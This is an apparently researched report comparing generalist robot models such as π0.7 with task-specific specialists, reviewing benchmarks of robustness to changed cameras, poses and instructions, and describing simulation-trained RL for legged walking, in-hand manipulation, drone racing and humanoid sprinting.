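The first generalist models needed tuning to do well at particular tasks. Yakefu and colleagues tested π0.5 on 30 tabletop tasks, with ten attempts at each. Copies tuned for a single task succeeded about 43% of the time, while models that each covered all the tasks for one type of robot succeeded 18% of the time. For the older π0, the figures were 28% and 9%.

This comparison favours the tuned copies. Each was trained on all the demonstrations of its task, up to 1,000, while the shared models received only about 50 per task. Different people also trained the two kinds of model. The shared π0.5 still did slightly better on a few tasks, such as opening a drawer (five successes against four), but ten attempts are too few to conclude much from that.

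RoboChallenge now has separate tracks for specialist and generalist models. According to *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), the specialist track uses 30 separate models, while the generalist track uses one for each type of robot. The report's model was entered in the generalist track but was also trained on the benchmark's demonstrations. A good score in that track shows that tasks can share a network after it has trained on them, which is easier than performing them without that training.

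### Toyota's controlled study

A team at Toyota Research Institute ran a much more careful test in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). "Large behaviour model" is the institute's name for a policy trained on many tasks. The team used the same design for every policy, a form of Diffusion Policy, and changed only the training. The generalist learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which covered more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and included public robot data. The single-task policies started from scratch.

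The study included 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and usually 200 per combination in simulation. The people running the real robots did not know which policy they were testing. They ran the policies in random order and reset the scene to the same starting point for each one. The team counted two policies as different only at 95% confidence, with a stricter threshold for each pair when it compared more than two.

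On tasks from its training data, the generalist without fine-tuning was about as good as the single-task policies in simulation. On real robots, it was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons and clearly better in none. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have lowered these scores.

Fine-tuning the generalist on one task at a time produced policies that beat the single-task ones overall, both in simulation and on real robots. Under normal conditions in simulation, though, the fine-tuned policies were clearly better on only 3 of 16 tasks and clearly worse on one, turning a cup upside down. In 89 of the 200 attempts at that task, the robot never left its starting position.

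The saving in data was more impressive. The generalist's original training did not include setting a breakfast table. After fine-tuning on 15% of the demonstrations, it got further through the task than a single-task policy that was trained on all of them and never finished. Across five complicated tasks in simulation, the fine-tuned generalist matched policies trained from scratch while using less than 30% of the data.

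In this study, broad training was mainly useful for making better specialists, as one would expect from Drexler's 2023 position. The best policies still needed a separate fine-tuning run for each task, so they did not meet the second condition.

### Turning a generalist into specialists by practice

A policy that only imitates demonstrations is unlikely to become much faster or more reliable than the people it copies. RL can go further because the robot learns from its own attempts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to improve its π0.6 model this way. (The star marks the version built for RL.) For each task, the method works as follows.

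1. The developers fine-tune the generalist on demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. A person labels each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps.
4. The system uses these predictions to label each action as positive or negative, and adds the label to the policy's text input. The policy then trains on all the attempts, good and bad.
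5. At run time, the label is always positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that it learned to associate with faster progress.

The label depends on the action's advantage, A. If the value function predicts R steps remaining now and R′ steps remaining after the robot has taken N more, then

A = R − R′ − N

Suppose a robot making coffee has 200 predicted steps left, and 50 steps later it has 120. Its advantage is 200 − 120 − 50 = 30, because it is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If it had 180 steps left instead of 120, the advantage would be −30. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task get the positive label, and so do all human corrections.

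This approach does not need the exact probability of each action, which many RL methods require and a flow-matching model does not readily provide. On T-shirts and shorts, two more conventional methods given the same robot data reached much lower throughput than RECAP.

Amin and colleagues tested the resulting policies on long, realistic tasks. The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso, 500 to fold a button-up shirt and 600 to assemble, label and stack a box. Compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, practice more than doubled throughput on espresso and button-up shirts and roughly halved the failures. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the button-up shirts. The company ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight.

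The harder jobs took a lot of practice. Box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. If each of the 1,920 attempts took ten minutes, the limit in the tests, the robots would have needed 320 hours. People also had to label the attempts and reset the scene. The company ended up with a separate set of weights for each task.

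### RL for precise tasks

Other methods leave most of the generalist unchanged. Amin and colleagues describe earlier work that used RL to train a small network to correct a VLA's actions, choose among actions the VLA proposed, or pick the random numbers a diffusion-based VLA starts from. These methods can be attractive for precise work, where the generalist usually gets the robot close and only a small error remains.

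*FIERCE* (2026) uses feedback about progress and failure to turn generalist policies into fast specialists. Its real-robot tasks are putting a peg in a hole and stacking cups with a Franka arm. Each version gets 300 practice attempts, with an evaluation after every 30. The 300 attempts don't include the initial training, resets or human interventions. The method makes the generalist a good starting point, but the policy that does the precise work is still a specialist.

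### How π0.7 uses labelled experience

π0.7 puts many of these skills back into one model. Physical Intelligence trained it on demonstrations from many robots, videos of people, web data and a large number of recordings in which earlier policies controlled the robot. The recordings include slow, clumsy and failed attempts. If a model simply imitated all of them, it would learn a mixture of good and bad habits.

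Ai and colleagues deal with this by describing each recording in the prompt. A prompt can give the overall task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler"), the speed, the quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake. Speed is given as the length of the whole attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, so 8,000 steps means 160 seconds at 50 steps a second. The prompt can also include goal pictures from π0.7's image generator. They randomly leave out parts of the prompt during training so that the model can work without them.

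During training, the labels describe what actually happened. At run time, the operator sets quality to 5 and mistakes to "false", and chooses a length that only the fastest 15% of recorded attempts beat. The system can strengthen the effect of these labels at each refinement step by combining two predictions:

direction = with labels + β · (with labels − without labels)

For example, if the model predicts a velocity of 0.4 with the labels and 0.3 without them, a β of 1.7 gives 0.57. This exaggerates the difference between the movements in fast, careful attempts and those in ordinary ones.

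In a laundry experiment, Ai and colleagues sorted human demonstrations by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With the labels, performance kept improving as they added worse data. Without the labels, the extra data could make the model worse. Labels therefore let developers use recordings they would otherwise have to throw away.

### One model against the specialists

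Ai and colleagues compared a single π0.7 model with the π∗0.6 specialists on T-shirts and shorts, diverse laundry (measured on button-up shirts), espresso and box building. π0.7 had no fine-tuning for any of these tasks. Its success rates were similar to the specialists', and its throughput was higher on diverse laundry and box building. It also performed nearly as well as separately fine-tuned versions of π0.6 on six other tasks, including slicing a zucchini, turning a shirt inside out and replacing a bin bag. On tasks that required memory, such as placing three mugs in a coffee machine one after another, it did as well as or better than fine-tuned models with memory.

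This is strong evidence that one model can meet the first two conditions on a varied set of difficult tasks. The throughput result is particularly notable because a generalist could easily have matched the specialists' success rates by working more slowly.

But the specialists came from an older model. π0.7 can use a history of camera images and pictures of the goal, and it was trained on more data, so some of its performance probably comes from these improvements. To measure how much performance is lost by sharing one network across tasks, the developers could tune π0.7 itself on each task with RL and see how much it improved. A large gain would mean that specialists still have an advantage when both start from the same model.

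### What π0.7 inherited from the specialists

π0.7's training data include the π∗0.6 specialists' own runs during RL. Ai and colleagues say this directly and describe it as a kind of distillation, through which the generalist can inherit the specialists' abilities. Matching the specialists is therefore less surprising than it would be for a model that had learned only from human demonstrations.

They trained two other versions of π0.7 to test how much this experience contributed. One was trained without recordings from autonomous evaluations, and the other had the recordings but no labels for speed, quality or mistakes. Both did worse than the full model on all four specialist tasks, especially in throughput, which shows that the model needed both the experience and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. The recordings removed from the first version came from many different policies,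 so the experiment does not show how much the RL specialists alone contributed.

Gato also learned from specialists, but each of its Atari teachers took 200 million steps to train from scratch. π0.7's teachers, the π∗0.6 specialists, began as copies of a generalist and needed hundreds or thousands of attempts. π0.7 could learn from their failures as well as their successes, and it exceeded their throughput on two tasks.

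π0.7 does not meet the fourth condition on these four tasks, because specialists produced some of its training data. The failure is less serious than Gato's, since each specialist was a temporary stage in developing the next generalist and most of its ability came from the previous one. The cost could still grow with the number of skills. If a hundred jobs each needed as much practice as box assembly, the robots would have to make 192,000 attempts.

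### Folding shirts on another robot

Each robot would need less training data if skills learned on one worked on others. Physical Intelligence tested this by running π0.7 on a pair of heavy UR5e industrial arms, for which it had collected no laundry data. Most of its folding data came from a much smaller two-armed robot. When the prompt included generated images of the goal, π0.7 folded shirts successfully on the UR5e arms 80% of the time. It gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the larger arms, although operators of the smaller robot often tilted the gripper.

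Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of experience with robots, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e and got no practice beforehand. Over three attempts each, they reportedly succeeded 80.6% of the time, though thirty attempts cannot give that percentage, so the rate or the count must be slightly off. They completed 90.9% of the task on average, compared with 85.6% for π0.7.

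The operators would probably improve with practice, so this comparison isn't a demanding test of what the UR5e can do. The transfer is still impressive because nobody had to build a shirt-folding specialist for the UR5e, although specialists on the smaller robot may have contributed some of the skill.

π0.7 can also learn some new jobs without new recordings of movement. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made some progress but didn't finish. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time. The developers then used those instructions to train the network that writes the steps, and the robot did about as well without the person. This still requires some training for the new job, but talking a robot through a task is much easier than building a specialist.

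It is hard to know how new such tasks are. After a long search of the training data, Ai and colleagues found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and related data from a public collection. Varied data clearly helped. On short tasks for which the company had collected no data, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance much more than removing a random fifth. Success rates were generally between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on unfamiliar robots, and often exceeded 90% on familiar tasks.

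### Tests by outsiders

Physical Intelligence built both π0.7 and the specialists, and ran the comparison itself. Outside tests of its earlier π0.5 model were less favourable to generalists without tuning. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, four other VLAs and three general AI models at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. Local testers invented tasks using the objects around them and ran two systems on each task without knowing which was which.

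Across 5,699 of these comparisons, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. The VLAs had trained on data from the type of robot they controlled, but not on the particular tasks. For all systems combined, success was 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

In separate tests, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each task and gave them 25 attempts at each. π0.5 succeeded 84% of the time on five tasks with a Franka arm and 93.6% on five with a pair of YAM arms. These tasks differed from the invented ones, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from tuning.

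The results of tuning varied between models. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker in 88% of attempts. On a humanoid robot, no model completed any of five tasks, even after tuning.

π0.7 is two versions newer than π0.5 and may do much better in such tests. Its closest matches with specialists, however, were on tasks in its training data, using its developer's own robots. For a buyer with one known job and a different robot, collecting a hundred demonstrations and tuning a good generalist has more independent evidence behind it than using the generalist out of the box.

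## How well do generalist robot models cope with conditions they were not trained on?

A hundred demonstrations can tune a robot model to one job, but someone may later move the camera, raise the table or leave the cup on the other side of the sink. LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which most VLA developers report results, barely tests whether models can handle such changes. It has four sets of ten tasks for a single arm, such as putting salad dressing in a basket, and good models succeed about 97% of the time. Researchers have since built versions of LIBERO that change the scene in controlled ways, and the same models do far worse on them.

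### What a LIBERO score measures

Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the 40 tasks and then test it on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes have the same objects, instructions and backgrounds as the training scenes. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy that had memorised one movement for each scene could therefore score very well.

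A high score is also weak evidence of broad training. Wang and colleagues found that with only five demonstrations per task, models without robot pretraining scored within three points of pretrained ones on average, as long as the whole network was trained.

LIBERO-PRO tests models by changing the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background. Scores fell most when the positions or the task changed. In the results listed in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% on every set of tasks under either change. π0.5 scored between 8% and 38%, depending on the set, when objects swapped places, but at most 1% when the instruction named a different object in the same scene.

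Zhou and colleagues also moved the target object progressively farther from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 failed once it had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The arm kept reaching for the old position. When the researchers removed the object, the gripper closed on empty air. They conclude that scores above 90% mostly reflect memorisation. That is hard to dispute for OpenVLA and π0, but π0.5 evidently locates objects to some extent, though not reliably.

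### Changing one thing at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of seven kinds of change, each tested separately, on ten models. The table gives the average fall in success across all ten and the success rates of two of them. OpenVLA-OFT is the version of OpenVLA that predicts decimal numbers directly.

| Change | Average fall, ten models | OpenVLA-OFT (normally 97.1%) | π0 (normally 94.2%) |
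|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position, angle or distance | 62 points | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 points | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Blur and other image noise | 40 points | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra objects, or a moved target | 30 points | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Textures of the table and room | 23 points | 92.4% | 78.5% |

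The averages are rough because several of the ten models are variants of OpenVLA-OFT. Some of the camera changes were also large, up to 75 degrees around the scene.

Still, there is good reason to expect geometric changes to be the hardest. A robot can reuse the movement from its demonstrations if it recognises the scene under new lighting, but the same movement misses if the arm starts somewhere else. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) explains that when a model expresses movements in fixed coordinates, the same intention can require very different numbers after such a change. Its model instead uses coordinates that depend on what the robot currently observes. It scored 69.7% with changed cameras and 66.0% with changed starting poses, compared with 98.3% under changed lighting.

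A camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot because it moves with the hand and keeps a close view of the object. When the outside cameras were changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera completely, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

More varied training data solves part of the problem. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied scenes. Success with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Later models have done better with changed starting poses without this extra training. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, trained only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, succeeded in 60.8% of the tests with a changed starting pose and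 80.0% of all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tests. The overall success rate is close to that of the best world-action models in Tang and colleagues' experiments, so quite different designs have reached about the same level.

Robots also have faults that tests with changed scenery don't reproduce. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 kinds of change, including false sensor readings and late commands, in 13,200 attempts per model. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. π0.5 did best under these changes, at 62.7%. On average, the models kept 33% of their normal success when something blocked part of the camera's view, 39% when the reading of the hand's position was wrong, and 48% when commands arrived late. They kept 78% when the researchers added an irrelevant object.

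Averages like these depend on how severe the testers make each change. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36% under medium blur and less than 1% under strong blur. TBD-VLA, which performs similarly under normal conditions, kept about 68% at all three levels. A buyer who expects a particular fault would learn more from a model's results at each severity of that fault than from its overall score.

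### Doing what the scene suggests

Driess and colleagues suspected that their robots were guessing the task from the scene. If every training recording of a certain table shows the robot picking up the soup, for example, the words add nothing. In the notation used earlier, Xu and colleagues split the policy into two factors:

π(a | o, g) ∝ π(a | o) · p(g | o, a)

The first factor, π(a | o), is how likely the robot is to take action a in this scene, regardless of the instruction. The second is the probability that instruction g accompanies that action in that scene. If the scene always comes with the same instruction, the second factor is 1 for every action in the data, so a policy that ignores the instruction fits the training data just as well. Robot data make this shortcut more likely because one recording may contain hundreds of different images but has only one instruction.

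Researchers detect the shortcut with counterfactual instructions, changing the words but keeping the scene the same. Fei and colleagues first gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the set of tasks that involve different objects, and fell substantially only on the long tasks. They then asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instruction had always been to get the alphabet soup. Both were on the table, but success dropped almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction to pick up the salad dressing with random letters, and the robot still picked it up.

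Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm in the table above, but this doesn't necessarily show that the models can handle new wording, because rewording would also have little effect on a policy that barely uses its instructions.

Extra words in an instruction can still disrupt such a policy. In *LIBERO-MOR*, adding even the mildest distracting content cut the success of OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to almost zero, while the other five models kept between 60% and 73% of their normal success. The first two may have learned to treat the whole instruction as a label for a movement, so an unfamiliar instruction matched no movement they knew. Xu and colleagues say earlier benchmarks showed this habit in most VLAs, but nobody has established that it caused these two failures.

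Changing how a model is trained can reduce the problem. π0.5 uses knowledge insulation, which protects the language model from the action expert's errors, but it still failed when the instruction named a new target. Xu and colleagues first trained the action expert on images and movements without any words, then added the instructions. In a simulated pick-and-place test, this raised the same network's success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers. On LIBERO-PRO's new targets, their best version scored between 12% and 62%, depending on the set of tasks.

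CaP-X, a modular system in which a language model writes programs that combine ready-made robot skills, also did better than π0.5 on those new targets. It scored between 14% and 18% on the three sets for which Xu and colleagues give results. These scores are low, but they suggest that a robot system can use a language model's understanding, and that VLAs lose access to it while learning to move.

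### Tests on real robots

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), Liao, Cui and colleagues ran 2,331 trials on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. For each task, they varied the positions of the object and camera and the height of the table, and gave points for partial progress. The fine-tuning demonstrations covered two quarters of the table, two camera positions and two table heights.

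Moving the object to an untrained part of the table hurt performance most, moving the camera hurt slightly less, and changing the table's height hurt least. The ranking may partly reflect how large each change was. The object moved about 15 centimetres and the camera about 76, while the new table height was only 2.5 centimetres from the nearest trained one. Liao and colleagues kept the lighting and the arm's starting pose constant, so their trials do not show how much those matter. They report that earlier studies found changes to the camera and starting position matter more than changes to lighting and background, which agrees with LIBERO-Plus.

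They also found that the losses from several changes roughly add up. Suppose a new camera position lowers a robot's normal score by 20% and a new object position lowers it by 30%. If the losses add, the robot keeps 50% of its score when both change. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes in simulation and likewise found that robots succeeded less often than independent effects would predict. Tests of one change at a time therefore make a robot look somewhat more reliable than it will be in a home where several things differ at once.

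Testing every combination takes 2,331 trials, or about 39 hours at roughly a minute each. To reduce this, Liao and colleagues tried fitting a statistical model to 30 random trials and using it to choose the most informative trial to run next. With a budget of 100 trials, this method typically matched the accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

Another approach is to give up controlled conditions and collect many comparisons from different places. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) did this at seven universities with one type of robot arm. A tester sets up a scene of their choice, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other, without knowing which is which. They then score each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and say which was better. A ranking method combines these preferences, allowing for the fact that a very easy or impossible task reveals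 little about either policy.

The first round had 612 of these comparisons. To check the ranking, testers also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. π0-FAST-DROID, the FAST version of π0 fine-tuned on a large dataset from this type of arm, came first. Some of RoboArena's organisers had also developed FAST, but the blind testing makes favouritism unlikely. The ranking from paired comparisons matched the full results more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. But RoboArena can't show why a policy failed, because the scene, the task and the lighting all vary together.

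Public rankings also give teams a reason to game them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a robotics researcher, describes teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. The organisers now mark models that have few results. The essay finds no clear winner across three leaderboards, though π0.5 had long stayed near the top, probably because it was trained on a large amount of robot data.

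π0.5 has since fallen well behind on one of them. NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, lists it at 28.0%. AMP1, a language model working as an agent, scores 86.0%, much as a language model with tools leads on RoboDojo. Two systems that combine conventional motion planning with small pretrained models score 42.3% and 34.4%. NVIDIA reports that its rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, but a similar order does not imply similar success rates on real robots, which were very low in RoboColosseum's tests.

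Competitions are also moving to real robots. According to The Robot Report, the AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 attracted 526 teams from 27 countries, with automated tests online and a final on real robots in Vienna. AGIBOT makes robots, so the event is less independent than one run by a network of universities.

### Would specialists cope better?

LIBERO-Plus compares narrower and broader training of OpenVLA-OFT. The standard version uses a separate model for each of the four sets of tasks, and another version uses one model for all 40 tasks. Across the full benchmark, the separate models succeeded 69.6% of the time and the joint model 67.9%. The largest difference was under changed starting poses, where the separate models succeeded 31.9% of the time and the joint model 21.7%. The joint model did four points better under changed lighting. Each separate model covers ten tasks and starts from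 the same generalist, so these results give little evidence about how a policy trained from scratch on one job would perform.

Narrow training did not make OpenVLA robust in LIBERO-PRO either. Zhou and colleagues used four separate OpenVLA models, and all of them failed when objects were moved. A single π0.5 model had some success on all four sets of tasks, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute this to broader training. RoboArena provides a closer comparison, because some of its policies started from PaliGemma, which had no robot training, and others from π0, which had. The top-ranked policy started from π0. Small single-task policies are also brittle, so the weakness is not specific to generalists.

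The LIBERO results are weaker evidence about generalist models that have not been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on 40 tasks in nearly identical scenes rewards memorising positions and may hide abilities the model had before. RoboArena and RoboColosseum avoid this problem by testing policies on tasks that the testers invent. Neither *LIBERO-MOR* nor NVIDIA's leaderboard includes π0.7, which Physical Intelligence tested in unseen kitchens.

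Failing to follow instructions is a more serious problem for a generalist than for a specialist. A machine that only packs soup does not need to be told which task to do, but a generalist policy does. If it does whatever the scene suggests rather than what it is told, the user cannot choose among the skills it has learned.

Sensitivity to the camera or the starting pose matters less in a factory, where the camera can be bolted down and the arm can start every cycle from the same position. These conditions can't be fixed in homes and shops, where a general model should have its biggest advantage. If the owner has to collect new demonstrations whenever the furniture moves, the generalist needs much the same upkeep as a specialist and fails the second condition for replacement.

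## Are walking and in-hand manipulation still learned by specialists in simulation?

The best results in walking, drone racing and turning objects within a robot's fingers have mostly come from small networks trained by RL in a physics simulator and then run on real machines. Developers traditionally trained a new network for each skill. Since 2025, though, single controllers have learned thousands of human movements, and VLAs have begun to send them commands.

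### How a robot learns to walk in a simulator

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in under 20 minutes on one graphics card. The simulator ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once, all controlled by the same network. The learning algorithm updated the network after every 24 time steps, with 50 time steps in each simulated second. After 1,500 updates, each copy had practised for 12 simulated minutes, which adds up to 34 days of experience across all the copies.

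The network receives the commanded speed, the robot's actual speed, its tilt, its joint positions and speeds, and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a simple feedback controller turns the targets into motor torques. The network learns to walk without demonstrations, from a reward with nine terms. At every step, the simulator multiplies each term by its weight below and adds up the results.

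| Term | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| φ(commanded speed − actual speed) | 1 | Rewards moving as commanded |
| φ(commanded turning rate − actual turning rate) | 0.5 | Rewards turning as commanded |
| −(vertical speed)² | 4 | Discourages bouncing |
| −(rolling and pitching speed)² | 0.05 | Keeps the body level |
| −(joint acceleration)² − (joint speed)² | 0.001 | Discourages jerky legs |
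| −(joint torque)² | 0.00002 | Saves effort |
| −(change in joint targets)² | 0.25 | Smooths the commands |
| −(number of collisions) | 0.001 | Discourages knocking the knees and shins |
| Time each foot spends in the air − 0.5 seconds | 2 | Encourages longer steps |

Here φ(x) = exp(−‖x‖² / 0.25), which is 1 when the error is zero and falls quickly as the error grows. If the command is to walk forward at 1 metre a second, a robot that does so scores 1 on the first term, one that walks at half that speed scores 0.37, and one that stands still scores 0.02. Bouncing at 0.5 metres a second adds a penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1, which cancels the reward for walking at the right speed. The torque weight is tiny because squared torques are large. If twelve motors each exerted 40 newton-metres, the penalty would be 0.38.

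None of these terms describes a gait, yet the policy always learned to trot. It also moved in odd ways, such as dragging a leg, until Rudin and colleagues adjusted the terms' weights. This tuning is much of the human work in the method.

The terrain gets more difficult as the robots improve, with step heights increasing from 5 to 20 centimetres and slopes reaching 25 degrees. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch moves to a more difficult one. A robot that covers less than half the commanded distance moves back to an easier one.

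Because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, the developers randomise the physics. Each simulated robot gets its own ground friction, from 0.5 to 1.25. Every ten seconds a push changes its speed by up to 1 metre a second in each direction, and its sensor readings contain random errors. A policy that can walk under all these conditions will probably also work on the real robot, whose exact friction and sensor errors nobody knows.

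Many developers add a teacher and a student. The simulator knows the exact friction under each foot and the true shape of the ground, while a real robot has to infer them. The developers therefore train a teacher policy that receives this hidden information h, which makes learning much easier. They then train a student to reproduce the teacher's actions from the robot's own sensor readings o. In its simplest form, the student's loss is

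Loss = average of ‖ student(o₁, …, oₜ) − teacher(oₜ, hₜ) ‖²

The student needs a history of readings because a slipping foot shows up in how the joints move over several steps. According to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), the student forms an internal representation of its surroundings by using this history to imitate the teacher. Gato's stacking data came from a similar teacher-student setup.

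The last step is to copy the finished network to the robot, where it learns nothing further. Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal walked up and down real stairs and over obstacles, but they had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres a second because of errors in its map of the ground. They had not used a teacher, and suggested adding one to solve this problem.

### From rough ground to the Rubik's cube

The teacher was essential in an earlier project with the same robot. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) first trained a rough-ground policy directly by RL, but it did not learn to walk in a reasonable time. With a teacher, their student learned to cross mud, snow, rubble and running water using only its joint sensors and a sensor for tilt and acceleration.

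The student averaged 0.45 metres a second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while a leading hand-designed controller averaged 0.20 on both. The hand-designed controller's average overstates its performance, because it often fell and only the time it spent walking successfully was counted. The student did not fall in these tests. It also drove two robots through four 60-minute missions without failure in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It could climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with a 10-kilogram load, nearly a quarter of the robot's weight, although the simulator had never included a load.

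Turning an object in the hand is harder to simulate than walking, because the fingers keep making and breaking contact with it. OpenAI's robot hand, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube from about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

OpenAI's main advance was to set the amount of randomisation automatically, starting with a narrow range for each physical property and widening it as the policy improves. The researchers tested this on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another until it drops the block or reaches 50 targets. On the real hand, a policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 2.7 targets, while one trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The longest-trained version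 averaged 32.0. Each policy had only ten trials, but the differences are large.

The same tests show that these specialists can depend closely on their hardware. An older policy averaged 18.8 targets when OpenAI first tested it, but 4.0 when the researchers retested it after changing the hand and the simulator.

NVIDIA later made the method much cheaper. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) used a four-fingered hand costing about a tenth as much as OpenAI's, three ordinary cameras and eight graphics processors. Instead of training a separate teacher, they gave extra information to the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training. The critic received 265 numbers, including the forces on the fingertips, while the policy received 50. They discarded the critic after training, so the real hand didn't need the extra measurements.

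Handa and colleagues' version of automatic randomisation tests the policy at the edge of each parameter's range. If the policy averages more than 20 targets, the range widens, and if it averages fewer than 5, the range shrinks. The range for the object's friction multiplier grew from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60. They report that their hand outperformed OpenAI's best camera-only results and did about as well as OpenAI's version that tracked the block with markers, though they note that the different hands prevent a direct comparison.

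### Drones and sprinters

Simulation-trained policies first beat human champions in drone racing. In 2022, a drone called Swift won several races against champion pilots on an indoor track, reached about 22 metres a second and set the fastest time. Its RL policy sent the same commands as a human pilot, for total thrust and rates of rotation, but its developers had used an external motion-tracking system to help train its perception.

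The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi banned external tracking, and the organisers supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. One network finds the gates in the camera image, a conventional estimator combines these detections with motion readings and a model of the drone, and a second network controls the four motors directly, 500 times a second. The control network has only three layers of 64 neurons and roughly 10,000 parameters, while π0.7 has almost 5 billion, about half a million times as many.

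MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It completed the two-lap course in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, while two human pilots racing for the runner-up places took 19.14 and 19.71. The official results list no finishing time for its three human opponents in the heats they lost to it, or for MonoRace in the final. The drone was clearly faster than the pilots, but not dependable at that speed. Bahnam and colleagues trained several control networks, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, at about 23 seconds each.

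MonoRace came only third in a race between four drones because it had no way to avoid collisions. Its developers hope to apply the method well beyond racing, and *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026) lists robot vacuum cleaners and dockside cranes as possible uses. Each would presumably need its own training, as Drexler would expect.

Humanoid robots have improved just as quickly. The table compares the best robot times of 2026 with the men's world records.

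| Distance | Robot | Human record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 seconds | 9.58 seconds |
| 400 metres | 38.15 seconds | 43.03 seconds |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

The half-marathon winner navigated by itself. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that only six teams finished the robot race a year earlier, all in more than two and a half hours. The two shorter times come from the World Humanoid Robot Games in August. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots also beat the human records for 1,500 metres and the high jump there.

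News accounts of the 100 metres and the half-marathon do not describe how the winners learned to run, but the developers of Tien Kung Omni, the fastest of the smaller robots over 400 metres, have described how it did. The robot ran with its hands in front of its face. Its engineers had designed a human-style arm swing, but RL in simulation produced the new posture instead, according to Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). Swinging the arms quickly would have heated the shoulder joints and used more energy. As with ANYmal's trot, the developers specified what to reward, and training produced the movement.

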